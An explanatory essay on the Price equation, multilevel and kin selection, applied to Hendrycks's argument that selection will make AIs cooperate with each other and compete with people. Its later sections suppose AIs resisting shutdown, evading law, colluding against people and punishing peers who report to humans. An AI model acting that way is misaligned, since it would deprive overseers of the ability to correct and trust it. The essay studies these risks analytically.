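# Multilevel selection theory and whether evolution favors cooperative groups of AIs

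## How the Price equation divides selection between and within groups

In evolutionary biology, multilevel selection theory describes how natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Its main claim is that a trait can spread even if it reduces its bearer's number of offspring, provided that groups with many bearers do well enough against other groups. Biologists developed the theory to explain cooperation among animals, but its mathematics does not depend on genes. It applies wherever some things leave more copies than others. This is true of AI agents, since people copy the ones that work well and drop the rest. The theory bears on whether selection makes AI systems cooperate with each other and on whether it makes them cooperate with people, two questions that are easily confused.

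The theory starts from a puzzle about altruism. Biologists call behavior altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness, meaning the number of offspring or copies it leaves, and raises the fitness of others, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys. A monkey that calls out when it sees a predator warns its neighbors but draws attention to itself. A silent monkey benefits from the others' calls without taking the risk, so it should leave more offspring than the callers around it, and calling should die out. Yet a troop with many callers may well outlast a troop with few.

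Darwin described selection both within and between groups in 1871. He granted that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but argued that a tribe with many such men would still defeat most other tribes. Many later ecologists assumed that evolution works for the good of the group. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this assumption into an explicit theory, proposing that group selection had adapted animals to keep their numbers in balance with their resources (Krupp, 2024, *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*). John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966 replied that selection between groups is too weak for this. Individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, which gives a selfish mutant's descendants plenty of time to take over a group of altruists. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had written in 1963 that group explanations deserved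 "reserve" as long as no mathematical model supported them. George Price, a former chemist, supplied the mathematics. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) announced a "new mathematical treatment of selection in general", and in 1972 Price extended it to populations with several levels. Hamilton used the extended version in 1975 to analyze selection between groups.

### What selection requires

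Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. A population evolves while its individuals differ from one another, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute a lot to the next generation tend to have offspring who do too.

Lewontin pointed out that this list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. It does not require scarce resources either. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth are under selection if one divides faster. The "individuals" also need not be organisms. If "population" replaces "individual", the same three sentences describe how one population gains on others.

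Several levels can meet the conditions at once, and selection can act in different directions at each. Lewontin's best example is a set of gene variants in house mice. A male with one copy of such a variant passes it on in more than half of his successful sperm, which favors the variant. Selection between mice acts against it, because mice with two copies die or are sterile. Where the variant causes sterility, a small population in which every mouse has two copies goes extinct. But in 1970 Lewontin found a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual and almost no direct verification.

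### The equation and its division

Take a population before and after one round of reproduction. Each parent has a value *z* for some trait. For altruism, let *z* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish individual, so that the average, z̄, is simply the altruists' share. Let *w* be a parent's fitness, its number of offspring, and w̄ the average fitness. In the form that Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, uses, the Price equation is

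w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz, without the bar, is the difference between one parent and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes in transmission, such as mutation. In a population of software, these would include any edits people make to an agent when they copy it.

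The derivation needs no biology. Each parent contributes *w* offspring with an average trait of z + Δz, so the new average is E[w(z + Δz)] divided by w̄. Subtract the old average, z̄, and multiply through by w̄:

w̄ Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄ z̄ + E(w Δz)

The first two items on the right, E(wz) − w̄ z̄, are the definition of the covariance, which gives the equation. (Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures fitness relative to the average, and w̄ then drops out.)

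None of these steps required the parents to be organisms, so they can just as well be groups. Write *Z* for the altruists' share of a group and *W* for the average fitness of its members, and suppose for simplicity that all groups start at the same size. Then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ)

Now ΔZ, the change in a group's own share of altruists, is itself the outcome of reproduction inside that group. The equation therefore applies a second time, within each group: W ΔZ = cov(w, z) + e(w Δz), where the small letters mark a covariance and an average over the members of one group. If offspring copy their parents exactly, Δz is zero for everybody and the last piece vanishes. What remains is

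w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[cov(w, z)]

The first part, the between-group term, measures whether groups with more altruists leave more offspring. The second, the within-group term, measures whether altruists leave more offspring than others in their own group, and it is normally negative for altruism. Frank notes that one can repeat the expansion as long as there are smaller units inside the larger ones.

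### Two groups of ten

Suppose group A has eight altruists among its ten members and group B has two. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1 and gains twice the fraction of altruists in their group, but each altruist loses 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Fitness of an altruist | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 on average |
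| Fitness of a selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 on average |
| Average fitness | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Altruists after | 16.8 of 22 (76.4%) | 1.8 of 13 (13.8%) | 18.6 of 35 (53.1%) |

The proportion of altruists falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Most altruists live in the group where everyone prospers, so the average altruist has more offspring than the average selfish individual, even though it has fewer than the selfish members of its own group.

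In the group with more altruists, average fitness is 0.45 above the overall mean of 1.75, and the altruists' share is 0.3 above the overall share of 0.5. In the other group, both are below by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.45 × 0.3 = +0.135. The covariance within each group is −0.08, so the within-group term, which is the average of the two, is also −0.08. The two terms add up to 0.055. Dividing that by the mean fitness of 1.75 gives 0.031, the rise in the altruists' share from 50% to 53.1%.

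### Where the result comes from

A covariance equals a slope times a variance, so both terms in the example can be written as products. The between-group term is 1.5 × 0.09, where 1.5 is the difference in average fitness between a group of all altruists and a group with none (2 in benefits less 0.5 in costs), and 0.09 is the variance in the share of altruists between the two groups. The within-group term is −0.5 × 0.16, the private cost times the average variance inside the groups. In a population that is half altruist, the two variances always add up to 0.25, so more variation between groups means less within them. With these costs and benefits, altruists become more common if more than a quarter of all the variation lies between groups, and in this example 36% does.

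That figure came from the example's split of eight altruists in one group and two in the other. Chance rarely separates them this much. If everybody scatters before breeding and forms new groups of size *n* at random, the variance between groups is only z̄(1 − z̄)/n. For many groups of ten, it is 0.025, a tenth of the total, and the altruists' share falls from 50% to 45.7% in one generation. In groups of a hundred, the share falls to 43.1%. If the whole population is a single group, there is no variation between groups, so the between-group term is zero and the share falls to 42.9%.

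Part of the advantage of small groups in this example is an artifact of letting altruists share in the benefit they create. An altruist in a group of ten gets back a tenth of that benefit, 0.2, so its net loss is 0.3. In a group of four it would get back 0.5 and lose nothing, and in a smaller group it would gain, so its behavior would no longer be altruism. Hamilton's 1975 paper avoids this by giving the benefit only to the other members. Khan goes through the steps in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a *Discover* magazine article about that paper. An altruist gives up *k* units of fitness and adds a total of *K* units to the rest of its group. Under random grouping, w̄ Δz̄ then equals −k z̄(1 − z̄), which is negative whatever the group size.

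Altruism in this strict sense can therefore spread only if altruists end up together more often than they would by chance. Hamilton measured this tendency with *F*, the correlation between two members of the same group, and found that altruism spreads when K/k is greater than 1/F. This amounts to Hamilton's rule if F is read as relatedness. In the example, K is 1.8 and k is 0.3, so K/k is 6. F is about 0.29, so any ratio above roughly 3.5 would have been enough.

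If the two groups stay sealed and grow under the same rule, the altruists' overall share peaks at 57.8% in the third generation. By then group A makes up most of the population, so little variation is left between groups, while selfish members keep gaining within it. The altruists' share falls below 50% by the sixth generation. The group structure has only delayed the takeover from within that Maynard Smith had warned about. Altruism lasts only if something renews the differences between groups, for instance if groups break up and re-form with members joining others of their own type.

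Migration reduces those differences, and for a long time most theorists concluded that even a modest amount would prevent altruism from spreading. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) attributes that conclusion to models that mostly covered interactions in pairs or linear public goods, where each helper adds the same amount, as in the example above. In the paper's analysis of more complex group interactions, altruism spreads from rarity at realistic group sizes and migration rates, provided that it is conditional. The thresholds in the two-group example therefore apply only to unconditional helpers with additive effects.

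### An identity, not a forecast

The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so no observation could contradict it. Some biologists consider this a flaw. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compare the equation to the old footballers' joke that a team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team", which is true but uninformative. Gardner answers that a child who has never seen the game needs to be told exactly that. On this view, the equation defines selection, and prediction requires models that make assumptions about a particular case.

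Frank says more specifically that the equation uses this generation's covariance to give the next generation's average, but not the next generation's covariance, so one cannot run it forward without further information. The six generations above were computable only because the example included a rule for everyone's fitness in every possible group. For real animals or AI agents, researchers have to work out that rule.

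The two terms also do not identify causes. If the trait in the example did nothing for anyone else and just gave its bearer one extra offspring, group A would average 1.8 offspring and group B 1.2. The between-group term would be +0.09, although no member would have any effect on another and the groups would be only lists of individuals. Krupp explains the general problem with a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober described. It holds large white marbles and small gray ones, and a divider with holes that only the small ones fit through. Shaking the toy sorts the marbles by color, but only because the gray ones are smaller.

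Contextual analysis, one proposed repair, measures how a group's makeup affects an individual's fitness when that individual's own trait is held constant. In the altered example this effect is zero, which seems correct. Gardner objects that the method still treats the individual as the unit of selection, so it does not capture group selection in the traditional sense. On either view, a positive between-group term is weak evidence that group life matters, and one also needs to know how members affect each other.

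### Two ways for a group to succeed

So far, a successful group has meant one whose members leave many offspring. Krupp separates this meaning, called multilevel selection 1, from multilevel selection 2, in which a successful group is one that founds many new groups. A group can succeed in both senses or in only one. For example, a tribe may grow huge without ever splitting, while a smaller one sends out a colony every generation.

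With software, the difference depends on what people choose to copy. Suppose a company runs two teams of ten AI agents with the numbers from the table, where the altruists are agents that spend effort on their teammates' tasks and score lower as a result. Their help benefits other agents, and whether it also benefits the company depends on what the scores measure. Suppose first that the company copies individual agents in proportion to their scores, whichever team they come from. The altruists' share rises from 50% to 53.1%, as before, because both kinds of agent score higher on the team with more altruists. If the company then shuffles all the copies into new teams at random, most of the variation between teams disappears and the altruists' share is likely to fall in the next round.

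If the company instead copies whole teams in proportion to their average scores, keeping each lineup intact, no agent displaces a teammate, so the within-group term is zero. The between-group term acts alone, and the helpers' share rises to 57.7%. The company might instead copy whichever team is cheapest to run, and then a team could multiply even if its members' scores stayed mediocre. Or it might never compare teams, keep both at ten agents, and replace low scorers with copies of their better-scoring teammates. The helpers' share then falls to 45.1%, even though the agents are the same and behave in the same way.

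## Sober and Wilson's case for group selection and the kin-selection replies

In the two-group example, the share of altruists rose overall but fell within each group. Biologists have argued for decades about whether to call this group selection. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that they should, and that many of their colleagues had dismissed group selection because they counted offspring in a misleading way.

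Sober and Wilson begin their argument by defining a group as any set of individuals who affect each other's fitness through a particular trait. For alarm calls, a vervet's group is the monkeys within earshot, while for grooming it may include only one partner. Such a "trait group" needs no border, and it may last only a small part of its members' lives before they scatter into the wider population. Wynne-Edwards and his critics, by contrast, had pictured groups as lasting, separate populations that survive or die out as wholes.

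Sober and Wilson call this counting error the averaging fallacy. In the example, an altruist leaves 1.86 offspring on average and a selfish individual 1.64. A biologist who sees only these averages may conclude that altruists are fitter, so helping is self-interested and spreads through selection between individuals. Sober and Wilson agree that the averages correctly show which type will increase. But every trait that spreads through selection has the higher average, so this way of counting would rule out group selection whatever happened in nature. Finding out which process was at work requires comparing individuals within each group, where altruists do worse than their selfish neighbors.

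The debate over group selection is about evolutionary altruism, which Sober and Wilson define by offspring gained and lost. They distinguish it from psychological altruism, a desire for another's good for its own sake. A microbe can be an evolutionary altruist without wanting anything, and a father who loves his child for the child's sake is a psychological altruist even though caring for the child raises his own fitness. The second half of the book argues that psychological altruism probably did evolve in humans, because parents who care directly about their children look after them more reliably than parents who help only to feel good. The case for group selection does not depend on that argument.

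### Kin selection

Most biologists already had an explanation for altruism. J. B. S. Haldane sketched it in a 1955 article that Birch quotes at length in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*. Suppose a rare gene makes its bearer jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of death. If the child is the rescuer's sibling, it has an even chance of carrying the gene, so such rescues save five copies for each one lost. The chance is one in eight for a first cousin, which barely outweighs the risk, and one in sixteen for a first cousin once removed, which does not.

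Hamilton turned this into a general rule in 1964. Altruism spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is relatedness, meaning how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the actor's trait. The gene doesn't have to be rare, and the population doesn't have to be small. Birch explains that organisms only need to interact with relatives more than with others, either because they recognize their kin or just because they stay close to where they were born.

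Sober and Wilson regard kin selection as one kind of group selection. A brood of siblings is a trait group, and the member that helps least does best within the brood, but broods whose members help more do better than other broods. On this view, kinship matters because it makes groups differ more from one another. In large families of full siblings, half of the heritable variation lies between families, whereas large groups formed at random hardly differ.

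### Muir's hens

A breeding program that began in 1982 shows how powerful selection between groups can be. Hens in a crowded cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay well at the expense of her cage mates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the program. The daughters of each sire lived together in one cage, and Muir either bred from the family or rejected it as a whole. Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens survived to lay them. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that survival got worse when breeders instead selected the best individuals from the same starting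 stock.

The cage mates were half-sisters, however, so both theories can explain the result. Supporters of group selection say that peaceful cages outcompeted violent ones, while kin-selection theorists say that hens spared birds who shared a quarter of their variable genes.

Muir and colleagues later tested how much kinship matters using Japanese quail, which also fight and cannibalize each other. They kept sixteen birds to a cage, housing half-siblings together in one line and unrelated birds together in the other, and selected both lines for body weight. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, which was indistinguishable from zero. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. But the statistical method for choosing breeders also counted relatives' records, so a bird got some credit for its cage mates'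 performance only if it lived in a family cage. Because the experiment changed kinship and the unit of selection together, it cannot show which made the difference.

Selection on whole groups can work without kinship. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes Wade's experiments with flour beetles, in which group selection raised or lowered population size even though the groups had formed at random. Kin-selection theorists reply that if an experimenter breeds from all the members of a group or from none, a member that helps the group improves its own chances of breeding as much as its neighbors', so its help is no longer altruism. The same is true of AI agents in a company that copies only whole teams. In all three experiments people did the selecting, so the results are little evidence of how often selection between groups happens in nature.

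### The critics

In 1964, in the paper that introduced the term "kin selection", Maynard Smith imagined mice that live in haystacks. One fertilized female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice scatter and found new colonies. In his model, altruists die out in every haystack that contains a selfish mouse. Altruism can persist only if purely altruistic haystacks are much more productive and colonies mix little, conditions he thought were rare in nature. Sober and Wilson objected that he had assumed the worst case instead of deriving it, since altruists in a mixed haystack may decline without dying out before the mice scatter.

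Richard Dawkins objects that only genes last long enough for selection to shape them. In his view, organisms are temporary vehicles for genes, and groups are even less cohesive. Krupp quotes his complaint that a generation of biologists "scatters the name 'group selection' around like confetti" over what is plainly kin selection. Sober and Wilson agree about genes but think this leaves open whether selection also acts on groups. A gene may spread because it makes its bearer run faster or because it makes its bearer's group prosper, and in the second case the group is a vehicle too.

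Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner complained in 2007 that the two camps used the same words for different things. If an altruist is paired with a selfish partner under the rules of the two-group example, the altruist leaves 1.5 offspring and its partner leaves 2. Helping is therefore altruistic by the multilevel definition. But without that help each would leave only 1, so the altruist gains by helping, and West, Griffin and Gardner would call this mutual benefit. They also consider kin selection the more useful theory. Krupp credits it with explaining many things, from sex ratios to sibling rivalry.

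### One result, two calculations

In groups of ten the helper loses by either definition, and the two theories give the same answer. The average altruist in the example lives in a group that is 68% altruist, and the average selfish individual in one that is 32% altruist. Relatedness is the difference, 0.36. The benefit is 2 and the cost is 0.5, and since 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 exceeds 0.5, Hamilton's rule correctly implies that altruism spreads. The rule also gives the amount, in a form that van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives from the Price equation:

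w̄ Δz̄ = (rb − c) × Var(z) = (0.72 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.055

This also equals the sum of the between-group and within-group terms. If V_B is the variance between groups and V_W is the average variance within them, the between-group term is (b − c)V_B and the within-group term is −cV_W. Their sum is bV_B − c(V_B + V_W), so the cost applies to all the variance and the benefit only to the part between groups. That part is 36% of the total, and this fraction is the relatedness.

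This calculation counts each altruist among those it helps. With Hamilton's 1975 method, which leaves the altruist out, relatedness is 0.29 instead of 0.36, but rb − c is still 0.22.

David Sloan Wilson accepts that kin selection and group selection theory are equivalent. In his *Master Class*, a conversation with Birch, he describes them as different perspectives on the same causal processes. Birch proposes treating kin and group selection as varieties of a single process and distinguishing them by how the population is structured.

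### What is left to dispute

Even so, the Price division can mislead about causes, as it did when a trait that benefited only its bearer still produced a between-group term of 0.09. Sober and Wilson's definition excludes this case, because individuals who do not affect each other are not a trait group. But Krupp argues that the problem remains even when relatives do help each other, because differences between groups may be just a byproduct of what individuals do.

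Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth proposed in 1987, removes the false group effect with a regression on an individual's own trait, *z*, and its group's average, *Z*:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z

Here α is baseline fitness, β₁ is the effect of the individual's own trait and β₂ is the effect of the group's makeup. In the original example β₁ is −0.5 and β₂ is 2. Multiplying β₁ by the total variance gives −0.125, and multiplying β₂ by the between-group variance gives +0.18, which again add up to 0.055. The two products are also the cost and benefit parts of Hamilton's rule, so a supporter of group selection who adopts contextual analysis gets the same figures as a kin-selection theorist.

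Contextual analysis can also find group selection where groups do not differ in success. The philosopher Samir Okasha shows this with genes that compete inside an organism, but the same two groups can also illustrate it. Suppose that food is limited, so each group always leaves ten offspring, and that selfish members each leave 0.5 more offspring than altruists in the same group. An altruist then leaves 0.9 offspring in the mostly altruistic group and 0.6 in the other, because altruists are weaker competitors. β₂ is therefore 0.5, and contextual analysis gives a group effect of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. The Price division correctly gives zero. Charles Goodnight, who defends contextual analysis, replies that selection between groups must be exactly canceling the effect of selection within them. Krupp answers that the fixed food supply already explains why the groups do equally well.

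Okasha also gives an example of the opposite error, in which the groups are organisms that each carry two copies of a gene. An organism with two copies of variant A leaves 16 gene copies, one with two copies of variant B leaves 8, and a mixed one leaves 12, of which 8 are A. Each copy of A therefore leaves 8 copies and each copy of B leaves 4, whichever kind of organism it is in. Under contextual analysis, the organism therefore has no effect, even though organisms differ in success because of the genes they carry. In a mixed organism, A gains as much by cheating its partner as it loses by belonging to a weaker organism. But a trait that affected only its bearer could produce the same figures, so no formula that uses only traits and offspring counts can distinguish the two cases. Krupp concludes that biologists need to establish the causes first and then choose a method that fits them.

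Another dispute is about whether groups become adapted as units. Williams argued in 1966 that a group can do well merely because its members are well adapted individually. Krupp gives the example of people who punish free riders, which they may have evolved to do because it helped their groups, or because it protected their own reputations and happened to help everyone else. A positive between-group term is consistent with either explanation. Gardner and Alan Grafen argued in 2009 that a group counts as adapted only if there is no selection inside it, either because its members are clones or because something fully suppresses competition between them. Sober and Wilson treat adaptation as a matter of degree, so a group can be partly adapted while its members still compete.

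### The 2010 dispute and after

The argument became much more heated in 2010, when the entomologist E. O. Wilson joined Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita in attacking inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. Inclusive fitness, the central quantity in Hamilton's theory, credits an individual with its effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of others. The three argued that this accounting depends on narrow assumptions and that ordinary models of natural selection can explain insect societies without it. More than 130 biologists signed a reply. Van Veelen quotes the critics of inclusive fitness as writing that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds" and its defenders as writing that it "is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

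The two sides were partly talking about different versions of Hamilton's rule. Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish a special version that needs restrictive assumptions, an approximate version for weak selection, and a general version that is always true. The general version gets its costs and benefits from a regression on offspring counts. But Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that anyone who has those counts already knows whether the trait has spread, so the rule predicts nothing new.

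Van Veelen calls himself an agnostic about group selection, and he thinks both camps were wrong to accept that it is equivalent to inclusive fitness. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), he accepts that Hamilton's rule works if an act of help adds the same amount however many others help. The rule can fail if the effect of helping depends on what others do. Suppose two partners can each join a hunt at a cost of 1, and each gains 3 if both join and nothing otherwise. If partners meet at random, hunters increase when they make up more than a third of the population and decline when they are rarer. With a relatedness of zero and a fixed cost, Hamilton's rule predicts that they always decline. The regression method makes the rule fit by letting the "cost" vary. It is 0.4 when a fifth of the population hunts and −0.5 when half does, so it no longer measures what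 joining a hunt costs.

His 2025 paper keeps the cost fixed at 1 and adds a term for the joint effect, an idea that goes back to David Queller in 1985. The new term has its own measure of relatedness, (1 − *r*)z̄ + *r*, where z̄ is the hunters' share of the population. Hunting spreads when three times this measure exceeds 1. If *r* is a quarter, hunting spreads when hunters make up more than a ninth of the population.

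The reviews that *eLife* published with van Veelen's paper show that the field is still divided. One reviewer thought the paper might be "a big step towards reconciliation". Another largely agreed but wanted clearer terms, and a third wrote that Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no extension. In his reply, van Veelen agrees that the standard rule never fails, which is why he thinks testing it is pointless. He wants biologists to find out which version of the rule describes which behavior.

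In November 2026 the argument was about inclusive fitness itself, which Fromhage and Jennions want to replace with "folk inclusive fitness", a measure that also includes the help and harm an individual receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that counting both the help an individual gives and the help it gets counts some offspring twice and overstates the benefit of helping.

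The basic condition for altruism is far less disputed. Nowak has maintained that a population's spatial structure can favor altruism even without relatedness. According to Why Evolution Is True's *How does altruism evolve?*, Kay, Keller and Lehmann re-examined the published models and found that spatial structure favors altruism only when it creates enough relatedness to satisfy Hamilton's rule. Sober and Wilson would say that spatial structure makes groups differ. Under either description, the benefits of altruism have to fall disproportionately on other altruists. Common descent can bring this about, but van Veelen notes that people who share a norm may also seek each other out.

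## Hendrycks's argument that AIs will cooperate with each other and not with people

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will tend to make AIs cooperate with each other and compete with people. Copies of an AI agent easily meet the condition that the benefits of altruism go mostly to other altruists. If a company runs a thousand copies of one agent and each copy helps the others, all the help goes to agents with the same trait, which the people working alongside them do not share.

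Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armies will adopt whatever systems perform best. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfishness. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and have no motivation to cooperate with people.

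Hendrycks argues that selection will occur among AIs because they will meet Lewontin's three conditions. AIs will differ because users want them for different jobs. New ones will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier systems, imitate competitors and reuse training data. And some will spread more than others. These conditions are easy to meet, and Hendrycks lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres as other things that evolve. Meeting them does not show that selection will outweigh what developers intend. He grants that whether it does depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete.

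Hendrycks illustrates the premise about selfishness with the instructions companies give their agents. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and more, so it will usually do better and other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off also has an advantage, because it stays in use.

### Kin selection and group selection among AIs

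Animals are often altruistic, and Hendrycks considers whether AIs might become so too. He argues that most of the mechanisms behind animal altruism could lead AIs to cooperate with each other but not with people. Reciprocity, for example, lasts only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs would have as little reason to cooperate with people if the AIs were far more capable.

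Hendrycks argues that kin selection would make AIs favor one another, because people are too different from AIs to help them spread their information. People are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and nobody would want AIs to treat people the way people treat cows. But he states the mathematical condition backwards, saying that kin selection happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, whereas Hamilton's rule requires it to be smaller. If relatedness between AIs and people is zero, any costly act of help would meet his condition, and AIs would evolve to help people however large the cost. This is probably a slip, since Hendrycks gives the rule correctly in a later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

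A more serious problem is that the comparison with cows is based on overall similarity, whereas relatedness in Hamilton's rule concerns a single trait. In a mixed population, two copies of the same agent have a relatedness of one, but two agents from unrelated developers may have a relatedness of zero, even though both are AIs. An agent that helped every AI it met would then be outcompeted by agents that helped nobody, just as it would if it helped people. Kin selection therefore favors helping copies and close variants, but not AIs in general. Hendrycks partly accepts this in an appendix, where he writes that an agent may do better to compete with a dissimilar agent than to collude with it.

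Hendrycks expects group selection to produce kindness within groups and hostility between them, as in chimpanzees, which cooperate with their own troop and attack others. He thinks AIs are more likely to see other AIs as part of their group than to see people that way, and that groups containing people will lose to groups made up only of AIs unless the people add value. His test is whether a group is "more effective than some subset of the group breaking off".

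The Price equation implies a different condition. Hendrycks cites the equation to show that selection does not depend on biology, but he does not divide it into between-group and within-group terms, and he does not cite Sober and Wilson. In the two-group example, the eight altruists in group A leave 2.1 offspring each, and the group averages 2.2. If the altruists broke away and formed their own group, each would leave 2.5. By Hendrycks's test, group selection should not work here, yet the altruists' overall share rises. A population can also pass the test when group selection has no effect. If every group has the same share of altruists, the between-group term is zero, however much each group would lose by splitting up.

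The equation does not imply that groups will be hostile to each other either. Group A outgrows group B without harming it, and Muir's peaceful hens did better than violent ones without attacking other cages. Harming rivals can benefit a group when groups compete for something fixed, such as a limited supply of chips. Even then, the attacker alone bears the burden of attacking, while every other surviving group shares the gain, so attacks are most advantageous when there are only two or three groups.

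### What Hendrycks means by selfish

In the same appendix, Hendrycks reconciles the claim that selection makes AIs selfish with the possibility that AIs evolve to help each other. He calls behavior selfish if it tends to spread one's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. For simplicity, he also applies the word to AIs that are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward people. His example is a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because its death protects relatives that carry the same information.

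In this sense, almost anything that spreads by selection is selfish. The label therefore has the same fault as the averages that Sober and Wilson criticized, and we can't use it to predict whether AIs will cooperate. *Evolutionary Pressures*, AI Safety Book's study guide to the textbook, nevertheless uses it that way. According to the guide, organisms may evolve altruism toward relatives, but nothing similar happens at the level of information, which is what matters for AIs. But companies copy whole agents, and an agent that helps its copies is in the same position as the bee.

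Hendrycks also argues in the textbook that altruism is unstable. He imagines a population of foxes that share food until one starts stealing from the common store. The thief's offspring survive a famine better than the other foxes, and eventually thieves take over. But the example has only one population, so selection between groups cannot offset the thieves' advantage.

In one passage of his 2023 paper, Hendrycks warns of a world "full of AIs locked in perpetual conflict", and in another he expects AIs to cooperate with one another against people. Which outcome is more likely depends on who belongs to the group.

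### Copies, teams and firms

If a group consists of identical copies of one model, selection can't act within it, as in Gardner and Grafen's groups of clones. Copies with different instructions or memories might still compete, but selection could act on those differences only if later copies inherited them. In a team of different models, the outcome depends on what the company copies, as in the earlier example of the two teams.

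The textbook describes a larger kind of group. Hendrycks imagines corporations run by AIs, where those whose AIs work well together drive out the rest. He gives a rule for when group selection can favor cooperation:

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here *b* is the benefit of helping, *c* is its cost, *n* is the largest size a group can reach and *m* is the number of groups, which has to be large. With 1,000 corporations of up to 100 AIs each, the benefit needs to be only 1.1 times the cost, but with 100 corporations of up to 10,000 AIs each, it needs to be 101 times the cost. Having a few giant corporations would therefore favor cooperation much less than having many small ones.

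The rule comes from a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, in which members never change groups and a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two and replace another group. AI agents might not fit this model. If most corporations rented their agents from the same few developers, the agents would differ little between corporations, so competition between corporations would have little effect on which agents spread.

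Firms may also include people. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and people do 60% of the jobs in one and 20% in the other. If the firm with more people grows by 10% and the other by 30%, people's share of all jobs falls from 40% to 38.3%, even if both firms keep their mix of staff. The between-group term for employing people is negative because the firm with more of them grows more slowly. It would be positive if customers preferred dealing with people and that firm grew faster. This supports Hendrycks's claim that people belong to a group only while they add value, but only as it applies to jobs. It doesn't show how AIs would treat customers or anyone else outside the firm.

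### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes that AIs cooperate in an "AI Leviathan", a coalition that would form with human help and restrain any AI that seeks power or exploits others. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, and the idea from what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the ordinary members of a human group unite against a would-be tyrant.

Such a coalition would change the within-group term by punishing selfish members. In the two-group example, a penalty of more than 0.5 offspring would make the term positive, and altruism would then spread even within a single group. But some AIs have to do the punishing, and those that leave it to others avoid the effort.

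Hendrycks warns that the coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that power often becomes concentrated. He also writes that helping AIs cooperate would be "catastrophic" if they decided to collude against people. Arrangements that punish an AI for exploiting its peers could also punish it for reporting them to people. A working Leviathan would make AIs cooperate with each other, but whether it protected people would depend on what its members treated as defection.

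To prevent collusion, Hendrycks wants the coalition to depend on people, much as corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. The algae pass up to 90% of the organic material they produce to the coral, which gives them shelter and nutrients. He sees little that people could offer advanced AIs in return for their help, so the dependence would have to be artificial. Developers might build AIs that function properly only when people are doing well. He thinks evolutionary pressure may eventually undermine this safeguard too. He also thinks a group of AIs with differing goals is plausibly less risky than one powerful AI. Hamilton's rule gives this some support, since unrelated AIs have less reason to make sacrifices for each other. But unrelated AIs could still collude if each of them gained from it.

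### Breeders and customers

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that selection by people would make AIs selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?* they compare AI development with domestication. Breeders choose animals for traits they want, such as docility, and developers can do the same with AIs, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

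Hendrycks had already rejected the distinction between natural and artificial selection in 2023. In his view, competition largely determines what AI developers choose, so nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. The textbook's example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed funding. Some employees who cared about safety left to found Anthropic, which then came under commercial pressure itself. Hendrycks adds that researchers can change course before they lose to a competitor, because they act on what they expect to happen. That makes them more like breeders than like animals under blind selection, although their foresight may still lead them to cut corners.

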